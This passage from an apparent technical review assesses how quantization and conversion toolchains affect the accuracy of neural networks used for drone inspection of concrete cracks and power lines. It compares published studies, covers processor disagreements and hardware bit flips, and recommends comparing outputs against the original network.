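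Post-training quantization (PTQ) lowered accuracy by 5 to 17 points (a point is 0.01 on these scales). With quantization-aware training (QAT), the change ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 2.2. The gains probably come from the additional training, since rounding adds no information to a network.

The "dynamic" TensorFlow version of MobileNetV1 still held FP32 weights, yet it scored 0.8214, against 0.8285 for the original. Two files that both compute in FP32 can therefore differ by 0.7 points in this experiment, so the 0.8 points that the same network lost with QAT may be just noise. PyTorch's dynamic versions matched their originals exactly, but ONNX could not convert them to run on the microcontroller. Zhang and colleagues credit dynamic quantization with preserving accuracy, but they ran no dynamically quantized network on the microcontroller.

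The separate scores for cracked and clean concrete also make it possible to work out which errors PTQ added. Assume that the test set holds 840 images of each kind. With 149 missed cracks and 372 false alarms, the F1 score for cracks is 2 × 691 / (2 × 691 + 372 + 149) = 0.726, and the score for clean concrete is 2 × 468 / (2 × 468 + 372 + 149) = 0.642. Those are the published scores for MobileNetV1 after TensorFlow PTQ. The same calculation for the other versions gives:

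| Network | Version | Missed cracks, of 840 | False alarms, of 840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1, TensorFlow | FP32 | 160 | 128 |
| | PTQ | 149 | 372 |
| | QAT | 122 | 179 |
| MobileNetV2, PyTorch | FP32 | 111 | 197 |
| | PTQ | 90 | 470 |
| | QAT | 91 | 181 |

PTQ made both networks report cracks in far more photographs of clean concrete, without making either miss more cracks. Raising the decision threshold would be unlikely to fix this, because a threshold high enough to bring MobileNetV1 back to 128 false alarms would almost certainly make it miss many cracks.

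INT8 cut the storage for MobileNetV1 in TensorFlow by two thirds, from 878 kB to 292 kB. The time per image fell 15%, from 17.4 ms to 14.8 ms, and the energy per image fell from 19.5 mJ to 16.5 mJ. The QAT version is also 292 kB and takes 15.9 ms per image. The uncompressed classifier already runs 57 times a second, so the speedup is small compared with the loss of 14 points of F1.

MobileNetV2 in FP32 does not fit on the chip because it needs 2.8 MB of storage and 2.5 MB of working memory. After QAT in PyTorch it fits, scores 0.8376 and takes 38 ms. The unquantized FP32 version of MobileNetV1 from PyTorch also fits, using 1.2 MB of the 1.4 MB of working memory. It scores 0.8482 in 21 ms, making it the best crack classifier that ran on this microcontroller.

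### A larger crack detector, and a test on a drone

In *Crack Detection on Concrete Surfaces Using the YOLOv8 Quantization Model*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger network, YOLOv8-l, which draws boxes around cracks. They trained it on 4,672 labeled photographs from SDNET2018, the data-sharing site Kaggle and their own surveys, then converted it to INT8 with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks on its processors. The mAP@50 fell from 0.954 to 0.919, and the best F1 score from 0.95 to 0.91.

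Recall fell from 0.93 for the original network to 0.87 for the INT8 version, so the share of cracks missed rose from 7% to 13%. This was with the confidence threshold at zero, where the software keeps every box. Ngo and colleagues describe the accuracy as close to the original's, which is fair for the mAP but not for recall. The confidence scores also shifted. F1 peaked at a threshold of 0.388 for the original and 0.000 for the INT8 version, so an operator who kept the old threshold would miss still more cracks.

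The time per frame dropped from 97 ms to 19 ms. Some of that speedup must come from TensorRT itself, because the original ran in PyTorch. The tests ran on a desktop PC with a graphics card, so the results show the effect of PTQ on a large crack detector but not how the detector would perform on a drone.

Tong and colleagues put the 2-bit network on a drone carrying a Jetson Orin NX. They used the drone to photograph concrete surfaces for an hour, which gave 3,300 images, and labeled the cracks afterwards. A full-precision MobileNetV2 trained on 3,000 of the images classified 99.33% of the remaining 300 correctly. They then retrained a 2-bit version on only 300 training images, chosen with their selection method, and it reached 99.00%. The retraining took 2.55 minutes, about a seventh of the time that training on all 3,000 would need.

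On the 300 test images, accuracy fell from 99.33% (298 correct) at 32 bits to 99.00% (297 correct) at 2 bits, a difference of one image. Three errors in 300 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 3%. All the images come from one flight, so the test images probably show much the same concrete in the same light as the training images. The accuracy figures also don't distinguish missed cracks from false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that a team can retrain a network between flights, which would help with a bridge that looks unlike the training data, but weak evidence that 2 bits are enough for finding cracks elsewhere.

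### Power lines and insulators

It is hard to find a power-line study that compares the same network before and after quantization on the drone's own computer. Riss and colleagues converted their insulator detector with TensorRT and report a "negligible impact on accuracy" without giving the scores before and after conversion. Papers on power-line detectors commonly report one mAP and a frame rate measured on a Jetson or a similar board. Unless the developers state the number format and computer used to measure the mAP, readers cannot tell whether it came from the network that achieved the frame rate or from the original network on a workstation.

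The clearest pair of scores comes from *Powerline Asset Detection and Condition Classification (InsPLAD)*, a model page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share networks. The detector, a YOLO11-s with 9.4 million parameters, locates 17 types of power-line hardware in InsPLAD, a public set of drone inspection photographs. The test covers 2,626 images with 6,324 labeled parts. The speeds were measured on the processor of an Apple M5 computer, which an inspection drone would not carry.

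| Version | Image width | File | mAP@50:95 | mAP@50 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1,280 pixels | 38.5 MB | 0.738 | 0.912 | 150 ms |
| INT8 | 1,280 pixels | 10.6 MB | 0.726 | 0.906 | 127 ms |
| INT8 | 640 pixels | 10.1 MB | 0.710 | 0.889 | 30 ms |

Quantization lowered mAP@50:95 by 1.2 points and cut running time by 15%, while halving the image width lowered mAP by a further 1.6 points and made the detector four times faster. The developer had calibrated on 800 real validation images, given each weight channel its own scale, and kept the output stage in floating point. Quantizing the output tensor, which mixes box coordinates with probabilities, had set every probability to zero. The same fault left the INT8 cucumber detector with no detections.

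These scores are for finding parts, such as insulators and their fittings, which is easier than judging their condition. A separate classifier judges condition, including rust, with a balanced accuracy (mean recall across classes) of 0.960. The developer has published only one version of it, so its accuracy before and after compression can't be compared. Three types of glass-insulator shackle, each with around 100 training examples, score only 0.34 to 0.47 for detection, and the developer warns users not to trust those results without human review. For these fittings, the shortage of photographs is a much bigger problem than the average loss of 1.2 points from compression.

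*Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (2025), a review, lists a much larger loss in a 2021 study of ceramic insulators, where mAP was 0.56 to 0.77 "onshore" and 0.24 to 0.27 "onboard". The gap of 30 points or more is too large for 8-bit rounding alone to explain. The study used two families of detector, R-CNN and SSD, and the ground computer may well have run bigger networks than the drone could. If so, the figures measure the total accuracy lost by moving the analysis on board, most of which would come from choosing a smaller network.

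### Detectors on drone computers, with other kinds of images

More careful measurements exist for images unrelated to inspection. *Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures* (Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares five small detectors on a Jetson Nano, using images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labeled object. The scores are mAP@50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

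| Detector | Parameters | FP32 | PTQ | QAT | Time, FP32 | Time, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoDet-m | 2.5 million | 38.5 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 21 ms | 7 ms |
| SSD-Lite-MobileNetV3 | 3.4 million | 41.5 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 32 ms | 9 ms |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 3.9 million | 42.8 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 89 ms | 28 ms |
| SSD-MobileNetV2 | 4.3 million | 40.1 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 38 ms | 11 ms |
| YOLOv5s | 7.2 million | 46.2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 142 ms | 45 ms |

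Post-training quantization (PTQ) reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points, and quantization-aware training (QAT) reduced it by 0.3 to 0.9. Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points over five trials, so the PTQ losses are clearly real, but some of the QAT losses are barely distinguishable from chance. YOLOv5s lost the most under PTQ but still scored higher than the other four detectors did at full 32-bit precision (FP32). NanoDet-m had the smallest loss but was the least accurate of the five, so choosing a network by the size of its loss would select the least accurate one.

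Jabbar and colleagues describe the data behind their PTQ figures inconsistently. They drew their 1,024 calibration images from the COCO validation set and write that none of them overlapped with the test images, but they also write that they tested on the whole validation set. An overlap would inflate the PTQ scores, though probably only a little, because calibration sets quantization ranges and does not train the weights.

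PTQ did far more damage in the tests by Rey, Bernardos and colleagues (2025), in *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models*. They trained two YOLOv8 detectors on 6,000 drone photographs of a small wheeled robot in a furnished room. The images come from the air, but they are not inspection images and contain a single kind of object. On a Jetson Orin Nano the results were:

| Detector | Format | mAP@50 | mAP@50:95 | Frames per second |
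|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8s (small) | FP32 | 0.977 | 0.861 | 27.0 |
| | FP16 | 0.977 | 0.862 | 37.9 |
| | INT8 | 0.919 | 0.797 | 41.2 |
| YOLOv8n (nano) | FP32 | 0.962 | 0.842 | 37.0 |
| | FP16 | 0.962 | 0.844 | 40.0 |
| | INT8 | 0.827 | 0.719 | 44.9 |

The nano detector lost 13.5 points of mAP@50 in INT8, and the small one lost 5.8. Scores on the more powerful Orin NX were practically identical, so the loss came from converting the network, not from a particular board. The stricter mAP@50:95 fell by about as much as mAP@50. Less exact boxes alone would have lowered mAP@50:95 much more, because mAP@50 accepts roughly placed boxes. This suggests that the INT8 networks missed robots, gave them low scores or reported robots that were not there.

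FP16 caused no measurable accuracy loss and provided much of the speedup. For the nano detector, INT8 processed 12% more frames than FP16 but lost those 13.5 points of accuracy, a poor trade for almost any inspection. Rey and colleagues also tried both formats on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer without an NVIDIA graphics processor. The available software handled neither format properly. The detectors ran no faster and accuracy dropped noticeably, so they kept FP32, which processed only 7 to 8 frames a second.

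Luo and colleagues used QAT throughout and ran two small YOLOX detectors on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the developer can rearrange for a particular network. Their bird and building photographs are not inspection images either, but some of the birds are only about 20 pixels wide in a frame of 3,840 by 2,176 pixels. Their formula for the effect of object size is

signal-to-error ratio ≈ 6.02 × b + 1.76 + 10 × log₁₀ N,

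in decibels, where b is the number of bits and N is the number of cells that the object covers in the network's internal map of the image. Every bit adds about 6 decibels. Take a layer with one cell for every 8 pixels. An object 24 pixels wide covers 3 × 3 = 9 cells, and one 200 pixels wide covers 25 × 25 = 625. The formula puts the small object 18 decibels lower, as if the network had represented it with 5 bits instead of 8.

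The derivation assumes that the rounding errors in neighboring cells are independent and that the signal uses the whole range. Neither assumption holds for a hairline crack whose weak activations all round down to zero, so the formula probably understates the problem for faint defects.

With the extra penalty for errors on small objects, the detectors lost 3.6 to 5.8% of their FP32 average precision. The smaller bird detector, for example, fell from 16.91 to 16.02, a drop of 0.9 points, or 5.3% of its original score. Detectors trained with ordinary QAT, without the penalty, lost 9 to 11%, so the penalty roughly halved the loss.

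Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2021) report almost no accuracy loss in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance*. Their network steers a 27 g drone and estimates the probability of a collision. Reducing it from 16 bits to 8 halved its memory use, and it still classified about 90% of images correctly. The drone also braked better and flew faster than its predecessor. However, the baseline was already a 16-bit network, and detecting an obstacle that fills much of the frame is easier than finding a crack.

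### Why the losses differ so much

| Source | Inspection images? | Compression | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | yes, from a drone | 2-bit QAT | −0.3 points of accuracy |
| *Powerline Asset Detection and Condition Classification (InsPLAD)* | yes, from drones (parts, not defects) | INT8 PTQ | −1.2 points of mAP@50:95 |
| Ngo and colleagues | yes, concrete cracks | INT8 PTQ | −3.5 points of mAP@50 |
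| Zhang and colleagues | yes, concrete cracks | INT8 PTQ | −5.3 to −16.8 points of F1 |
| | | INT8 QAT | −3.7 to +2.2 points of F1 |
| Jabbar and colleagues | no | INT8 PTQ | −1.1 to −3.2 points of mAP@50 |
| | | INT8 QAT | −0.3 to −0.9 points of mAP@50 |
| Rey and colleagues | no | INT8 PTQ | −5.8 and −13.5 points of mAP@50 |
| Luo and colleagues | no | INT8 QAT | −0.8 to −1.4 points of mAP@50:95 |

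Small differences between the rows mean little, because every team used its own images and its own score. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices matter in a comparison of vision-language models with conventional classifiers on InsPLAD photographs. The vision-language models led by 13 to 15 points in a simple test for defects, but this lead disappeared when both groups were tested on the same 2,021 images. In a harder test with seven classes, one conventional classifier trailed one of the vision-language models by 20.5 points, but led it by 0.6 points when given larger input images.

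Results varied most for rare defects. Peeling paint had only four test images, so a single photograph changes the recall for that class by 25 points and the seven-class average by 3.6 points, which is as large as many of the quantization losses in the table. A before-and-after comparison on the same images avoids most of these problems, but a few photographs can still determine the result if rare defects are included.

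Accuracy loss depends on the task because a quantized classifier changes its answer only if the rounding error exceeds the gap between its two highest scores. As a hypothetical example, suppose rounding shifts that gap by up to 0.3. A photograph that scores 4 for "crack" and 1 for "clean" would keep its label, but one that scores 2.1 and 2.0 could flip. Nearly all of Tong and colleagues' photographs apparently had wide gaps, since the FP32 network got 298 of 300 right. Zhang and colleagues' FP32 classifiers got 15 to 20% of their images wrong, so many more of those images must have narrow gaps.

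Tong and colleagues also tested 2-bit MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. When they trained it on a tenth of the data, it lost 7 points, compared with a third of a point on the concrete photographs, which have only two classes. Having few classes does not guarantee a small loss, though. Rey and colleagues' detectors had only one kind of object to find, and PTQ still reduced their accuracy badly. A detector has to produce coordinates and confidence scores for thousands of positions in each image, so rounding can introduce errors in more places.

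The choice between PTQ and QAT has the most consistent effect. In both studies that compared them, QAT scored higher for every network. This choice also partly explains the odd contrast between the 2-bit and 8-bit crack classifiers, because the 2-bit network was retrained with the rounding in place and the worst 8-bit ones were not.

Using fewer bits lowers accuracy when everything else stays the same. On CIFAR-100, again with a tenth of the data, Tong and colleagues got 72.0% with 4 bits, 71.0% with 3 and 65.6% with 2. In those tests they quantized only the weights and left the activations in full precision. If they did the same on the drone, faint responses to cracks could not have rounded to zero, and the 2-bit quantization was less severe than the term suggests.

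Network size is a less reliable guide to accuracy loss. In Rey and colleagues' tests, the smaller YOLOv8 lost more than twice as much as the larger one, which fits the earlier finding that small networks have less spare capacity. In the Jetson Nano comparison, however, the loss under PTQ rose almost in step with the number of parameters. Jabbar and colleagues attribute this to design. YOLOv5s and EfficientDet-D0 use an activation function with no upper limit, so their activations spread over a wider range, while one of the MobileNet detectors uses a function capped at 6. NanoDet-m also uses an unlimited function but lost the least, which they attribute to how its output stage predicts boxes. The five detectors differ in all these respects, so the experiment cannot separate the causes.

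Developers can also design a network for quantization from the start. Jabbar and colleagues cite YOLO-NAS, a family of detectors designed through an automated search for networks that tolerate INT8. It loses only 0.45 to 0.65 points under PTQ.

How much accuracy a network loses depends on the toolchain in ways that are hard to predict. Of the three toolchains that Zhang and colleagues tried, PyTorch's PTQ reduced accuracy least on MobileNetV1 and most on MobileNetV2. They suspect that the additional operations PyTorch inserts lose information in MobileNetV2's block structure. The ONNX version of MobileNetV1 stores its weights in INT8 but converts them back to FP32 for the multiplications, which makes it slower but more accurate than the TensorFlow version. Conversion can cause much larger losses. One transformer-based detector, for example, lost 43% of its mAP.

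It is least certain how much of the loss comes from the calibration images, because none of these experiments varied them while holding the rest fixed. Changing only the range method nearly halved the average precision of the aerial people detector, so an unsuitable calibration could easily account for a loss as large as the 13.5 points reported by Rey and colleagues. The InsPLAD developer and Jabbar and colleagues both calibrated on images from the same collection as their test images, so an operator who calibrates on one bridge and inspects another should expect a larger loss than the published one.

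## Errors introduced by conversion software and processors

After training and quantization, several programs process a network before it runs on a drone, and most of them can change its outputs without producing an error message. The developer exports the network from the training framework to an exchange format, usually ONNX. A compiler, often from the chip's manufacturer, translates that file into instructions for the chip. On the drone, a runtime program loads the compiled network and passes each photograph to the driver, the software that controls the chip.

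### From the training framework to the chip

Before the network runs, other code shrinks the photograph to the network's input size. A developer who rewrites this code for the drone can easily change the result. Shin compared two common methods on ImageNet photographs: squashing the whole picture into a square, and resizing it in proportion before cropping. Accuracy differed by 1.07 points, about nine times the 0.12-point loss from quantization. Squashing a 4:3 drone photograph makes a vertical crack a quarter thinner than cropping does.

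Export can fail while appearing to succeed. When Shin converted a network to an older version of ONNX, the tool returned a success code but wrote an invalid file. Similarly, the "dynamic" crack classifier still held FP32 weights.

Compilers support only some of the operations a network may contain. In *A Case Study on Energy-Efficient Edge AI Crack Segmentation* (2026), a network that outlines cracks lost accuracy on the Coral Edge TPU, a small AI chip. The researchers replaced its transposed convolutions, which are trained layers that enlarge the network's internal map of the image, with a simpler step that copies each value into the neighboring cells. The Raspberry Pi and the Jetson ran the network with its original layers, so the Coral ran a different network from the other two.

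Dhahri and Urban (2025), in *Quant-Trim in Practice*, point out that manufacturers' compilers scale and clip numbers differently, often without showing how, so the same trained network can be accurate on one chip and inaccurate on another. They propose a training method that introduces simulated rounding gradually and limits extreme weights, to keep one network accurate across several compilers. The manufacturers' own settings are still a sensible starting point. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) tested three vision networks on four NPUs (neural processing units, chips built to run neural networks). In a controlled comparison of model conversion, the manufacturers' recommended settings improved both speed and accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations. In the complete deployed system, however, faster networks did not always keep their accuracy.

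If the runtime cannot use the AI chip, it may run the network on the ordinary processor (CPU) without warning. One of Shin's runtimes listed NVIDIA's TensorRT as available but ran on the CPU because a library file was missing, so each image took 11.83 ms instead of 0.41 ms. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, had a similar problem on a Raspberry Pi. The runtime accepted their request for XNNPACK, a faster software library, but the log of every run showed the standard CPU code. They had to discard the comparison, and they recommend checking the log of each run instead of the list of available options.

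A network running on a CPU can also be slower in INT8 than in FP32. Shin timed the ResNet-50 classifier in both formats on four CPUs. INT8 was 1.8 times faster on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 2.1 times faster on the CPU of a Jetson AGX Orin. Both CPUs have an instruction that multiplies several pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products in one step. The other two CPUs lack this instruction, and INT8 was 1.8 times slower on the Intel Core i9 and 1.7 times slower on the small i.MX8M Nano. Quantization could therefore make a drone's network too slow to keep up with the camera, even if all its outputs stayed correct.

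### The same 8-bit file on different processors

Shin, at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, also tested whether processors give the same answers when they run the same INT8 file with the same scales. The only thing left to vary was the integer kernel, the routine that multiplies, adds and rescales the 8-bit numbers. The test used ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and counted how often two processors chose the same class:

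| Processors compared | Integer kernel | Same answer in FP32 | Same answer in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | different | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Intel Core i9 | different | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | different | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson AGX Orin GPU and its CPU | different | 1,000 | 961 |
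| DEEPX DX-M1 and its host CPU | different, with different scales | – | 939 |

Two boards from different manufacturers gave the same answer for every photograph, while the graphics processor (GPU) and the CPU inside one Jetson gave different answers for 39. Similar hardware therefore does not guarantee similar answers. The DEEPX chip is a special case because its compiler set its own scales, so the pair that included it differed in more than the kernel.

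Shin attributes the disagreements to the rescaling step, which each kernel does differently. Related work supports this. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) compared two INT8 kernels for language models. In every layer of two models, the sums stayed below 2²⁴, and FP32 can represent every whole number up to that limit, so the sums lost no precision. *MLVC* (2026) describes a video format that needs identical results on the sending and receiving devices. INT8 was expected to guarantee this, but even a very simple quantized network gave different outputs on most combinations of devices. One runtime apparently cut off the fraction instead of rounding when the scales were in FP16, so that 3.7 would become 3 on one device and 4 on another.

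An accuracy report would probably not show these disagreements. The Jetson's GPU classified 76.2% of the photographs correctly in INT8 and its CPU 75.0%, a gap small enough to be mistaken for chance. Shin describes the disagreements as neutral on balance because answers that became wrong on one processor were largely offset by others that became right, but this does not help an engineer who needs to find a particular crack.

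One possible remedy is to make every scale a power of two. Rescaling then only shifts the binary digits, which every kernel should do identically, and this had worked for two kernels on a single GPU. When Shin tried it on the Raspberry Pi 5 and the Intel processor, the number of photographs on which they agreed fell from 958 to 919, or to 869 when every scale was rounded up. Powers of two are coarser than the original scales, and the kernels on these two processors apparently did not process them as shifts.

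These results come from one unit of each device and from photographs of everyday objects in 1,000 classes. Processors running a crack classifier could disagree more or less often, depending on how many of its decisions are close. The tested processors also ran different versions of the runtime, but this cannot explain all the disagreements, because the two boards that agreed on all 1,000 photographs had different versions too. The accuracies are less reliable than the agreement counts. Shin found that a 1,000-photograph subset of ImageNet overstated accuracy by 9.77 points on average compared with the full 50,000.

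### Chips that need their own quantization

In the most serious failure in Shin's study, an INT8 version of ResNet-50 compiled and ran on a Qualcomm chip without an error, but its accuracy was 0.5% instead of 75%. Qualcomm's software had discarded the quantization scales stored in the file. The same file reached 75.3% on an Intel CPU, and an FP16 version reached 74.5% on the Qualcomm chip, so neither the file nor the chip was generally faulty. When Qualcomm's own tool quantized the model, accuracy recovered to 73.5% and the time per image fell from 1.05 ms to 0.75 ms.

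DEEPX's compiler stopped with an error when Shin gave it the same kind of file. When given the FP32 network instead, the compiler quantized it itself, and the result was 76.6% accurate. An error at this stage delays the developer, but a file that runs and gives wrong answers can end up on an aircraft.

Results also depend on which company's software chooses the ranges. Shin quantized DETR, a detector built partly from transformer layers, the type used in language models. With ONNX Runtime's quantizer, mAP fell from 0.4207 to 0.2402, a loss of 43%. Scores for small objects fell by 77 to 85%, a concern for inspections that look for small defects. The overall loss was nearly the same on the Jetson. Quantizing only the convolutional layers at the front lowered mAP to 0.2653, and quantizing only the transformer lowered it to 0.2391, so the damage did not come from a single part of the network.

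DEEPX's compiler kept DETR's mAP at 0.4385, compared with 0.4377 in FP32, by leaving most of the transformer in FP32 on the host CPU. Each image took about a second, with 88% of that time spent on the CPU, so this approach lost nearly all of the speed that the chip was meant to provide.

Both tools quantized the convolutional layers, and DEEPX's compiler quantized slightly more than that, but ONNX Runtime's version lost 36.9% of its mAP while DEEPX's lost none. Shin attributes the difference to range calibration, for which ONNX Runtime used the minimum and maximum over 100 images and DEEPX used a moving average. This is plausible, but Shin inferred it by ruling out other explanations and did not test both methods in the same tool. The aerial people detector, by contrast, did far worse with the moving average. A calibration method that works in one company's tool may therefore fail in another's,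 or on another network.

### Do ARM processors always agree?

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra report that INT8 makes outputs identical across ARM processors, the type found in Raspberry Pi and Jetson computers. Their conclusion looks like the opposite of Shin's.

The main test ran two classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5 with 500 ImageNet photographs. Only the Pi 5 has the combined multiply-and-add instruction, so the XNNPACK library should use different kernels on the two boards. The timing fits this, since ResNet50V2 ran five times faster in INT8 than in FP32 on the Pi 5 but no faster on the Pi 4. Even so, every output was byte-for-byte identical on both boards, as was every intermediate result captured for a sample of 50 photographs.

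They also explain why the sums must agree. XNNPACK keeps weights between −127 and 127, so the product of a weight and an 8-bit activation is at most 127 × 128 = 16,256 in size. A 32-bit register can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products. The widest layers in these networks have 2,048 channels, so the sums don't overflow and the order of the additions makes no difference. Older Intel processors, by contrast, have an instruction that adds pairs of products in 16 bits. With activations of 200 and 210 and weights of 90, the sum is 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900, which the processor clips to 32,767. Kernels that pair the numbers differently clip different sums, so their results can differ.

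The measurements conflict less than the conclusions do. Shin found that processors with the same kernel always give the same results. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra add that different kernels can also give the same results if they rescale in the same way, as XNNPACK's two kernels apparently do. Shin's Intel processor lacks the newer instruction that avoids clipping, so clipping may have caused some of the differences that Shin attributes to rescaling.

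Shin's i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5, both ARM computers, gave different results on 35 photographs when running ONNX Runtime. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found no differences between comparable processors with that runtime, but they warn that it probably used the same generic kernels on all their boards. Shin's i.MX8M Nano also had an older version of ONNX Runtime than any other processor in the study, which might explain the differences. The claim that ARM processors always agree therefore holds only for XNNPACK on the two boards tested, and developers can't rely on it for other runtimes.

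The two studies also seem to disagree about FP32 because they measured different things. Shin compared the predicted class, which never changed. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared the raw scores from two FP32 kernels on one Raspberry Pi. The scores differed slightly for all 1,000 test images, but the predicted class again stayed the same. Such differences could affect a drone that acts on a confidence score.

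### A porting fault that looked like a quantization loss

*Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Francesconi and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of accuracy unrelated to rounding. Its detector runs on board a satellite and finds damaged buildings by comparing a new image with one taken before a disaster. The two images never line up exactly, and a drone comparing a bridge with last year's photographs would face the same difficulty.

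To correct the misalignment, their network slides the features of one image over those of the other to find the offset where they match best, then shifts the new image's features by that amount. The shift is rarely a whole number of cells, so an operation called grid sampling interpolates between neighboring cells. In simulation, with the images 400 pixels out of line, the network reached an mAP@50 of 49.4%, compared with 26.6% for a network that was only trained on shifted images.

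On a Jetson AGX Orin, the version with this correction lost 3.24 points, falling from 57.63% to 54.39%, although it ran in FP16. Goudemant and colleagues treat this as a porting fault for two reasons. First, their other networks lost less than 0.4 points in FP16 on the same computer, and even the INT8 version of the plain detector lost only 0.31. Second, the drop appeared only in the network that uses grid sampling, whose output on the Jetson differed from its output in PyTorch.

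Goudemant and colleagues suspect that the two programs number the grid cells differently. Some software places the edge of the grid at the center of the outermost cell and some at its outer border. Confusing the two shifts the features by up to half a cell, or 4 pixels on the finest map, where a cell covers 8 pixels. They had not yet found the fault when they published, so this cause is still an inference. Running the same network in FP32 on the Jetson would be a more direct test, because a porting fault would remain and a rounding loss would disappear. Their other target, a Versal chip from Xilinx, could not run the operation, so nobody could deploy the faulty version there by accident.

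### Faults in the hardware

A neutron from cosmic radiation can also change a network by striking a chip and flipping a bit stored in its memory. The effect depends on the number format. In FP32, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.8 turns it into about 2.7 × 10³⁸. In INT8, the same weight is stored as the integer 102, and flipping its highest bit gives −26, or about −0.2. This value is wrong but still within the normal range, which is one reason engineers often expect 8-bit networks to tolerate faults better.

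In *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021) placed a chip that classified handwritten digits in a neutron beam for about 64 hours, equivalent to about 3 million years of natural exposure. The INT8 circuit was 72% less likely than the FP32 one to produce a corrupted output, mainly because it took up 64% less of the chip and so was a smaller target. It was also faster, and completed over six times as many runs between failures. When an output was corrupted, the predicted digit changed in about 15% of cases in INT8 and 7% in FP32. Multiplying the two effects still gives INT8 about 40% fewer wrong digits for the same radiation.

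In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) used software to flip bits in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. In the INT8 version, flips in the 8-bit weights had little effect except in the first layer. Flips in the biases, which stay in 32 bits, did much more damage, and a single high-order flip in the last layer's biases changed the labels of about 37% of pixels on average. Pruning 99% of the parameters made the network more sensitive to flips because each remaining parameter mattered more.

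Ribes, Malek and colleagues, in *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, found the reverse for weights. They flipped single random bits in small classifiers, and the FP32 versions never lost more than about half a point on average. An 8-bit classifier lost up to 10.4 points, depending on the layer, and its pruned version lost up to 40.5. A random flip in an FP32 number usually lands in the 23 bits that hold its fine detail and changes almost nothing. In an 8-bit number, several of the bits matter. Size probably explains much of the contrast with the road-scene network, which has 31 million parameters. The classifier has fewer than a million, so each of its weights counts for far more.

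A permanent defect in the processor is much worse than a flipped bit, because it can corrupt every calculation. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, simulated 1,174 defects in a small processor's integer multiplier, each leaving one wire stuck at 0 or 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes, fell by 72.7 points on average. Most defects either did little harm or reduced the network to guessing. Porsia and colleagues conclude that 8-bit networks may be less robust than engineers think. They did not test a floating-point multiplier, so the experiment does not show that FP32 would do better.

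Flipped bits are probably too rare to worry most drone operators. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues estimate about five flips an hour in their unpruned INT8 network, assuming a memory failure rate of 20 FIT per megabit. This estimate seems to contain a unit error. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, and the network occupies about 238 megabits, so the rate works out to one flip in roughly 24 years.

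Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra measured temperatures of 88 to 91 °C on a Raspberry Pi 5 that ran a classifier continuously. The time per image varied, but the classifications did not change.

### Comparing every answer with the original network's

Shin recommends retesting an INT8 network on every processor that will run it. For a drone, this means running the network on the aircraft's computer with a fixed set of inspection photographs and comparing every output with the original network's. The set should contain real defects, including faint ones, and the same difficult conditions as the calibration images. The developer should load the photographs where camera frames normally enter the software, so that the test includes the resizing code.

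If the answers differ, intermediate versions show where the change occurred:

| Version | Where it runs | What a new difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, FP32 | training framework on a workstation | (reference) |
| Exported file, FP32 | workstation | export or resizing code |
| Compiled network, FP32 or FP16 | drone | an unsupported or faulty operation, as in the building-damage detector |
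| Compiled network, INT8 | drone | scales, calibration or rescaling |

For a classifier, the developer can count the photographs whose class differs between the two versions. For a detector, they need to match the boxes, for instance by requiring the same class and an IoU of at least 0.5, and list every box that appears in only one version. Comparing only final accuracies would hide changes that cancel out. Checking the rounding error layer by layer is no substitute for comparing outputs, since Shin found practically no correlation (−0.03) across 21 layers between a layer's rounding noise and its effect on accuracy.

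Some differences between the original and converted models are normal. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that conversion to INT8 changed the predicted class of 40 of 500 photographs for MobileNetV2 and 34 of 500 for ResNet50V2. Someone therefore has to check each photograph whose predicted class changed, using labels or an engineer's judgment, to see which answer is right and whether a real defect was lost. Comparing the two versions cannot reveal a defect that both miss.

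The test needs more photographs to find rarer changes. Ten would expose a collapse like the one on the Qualcomm chip. If a processor changed 4% of answers, as in Shin's study, 100 photographs would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of showing at least one change. If no answer changes in 300 photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of photographs.

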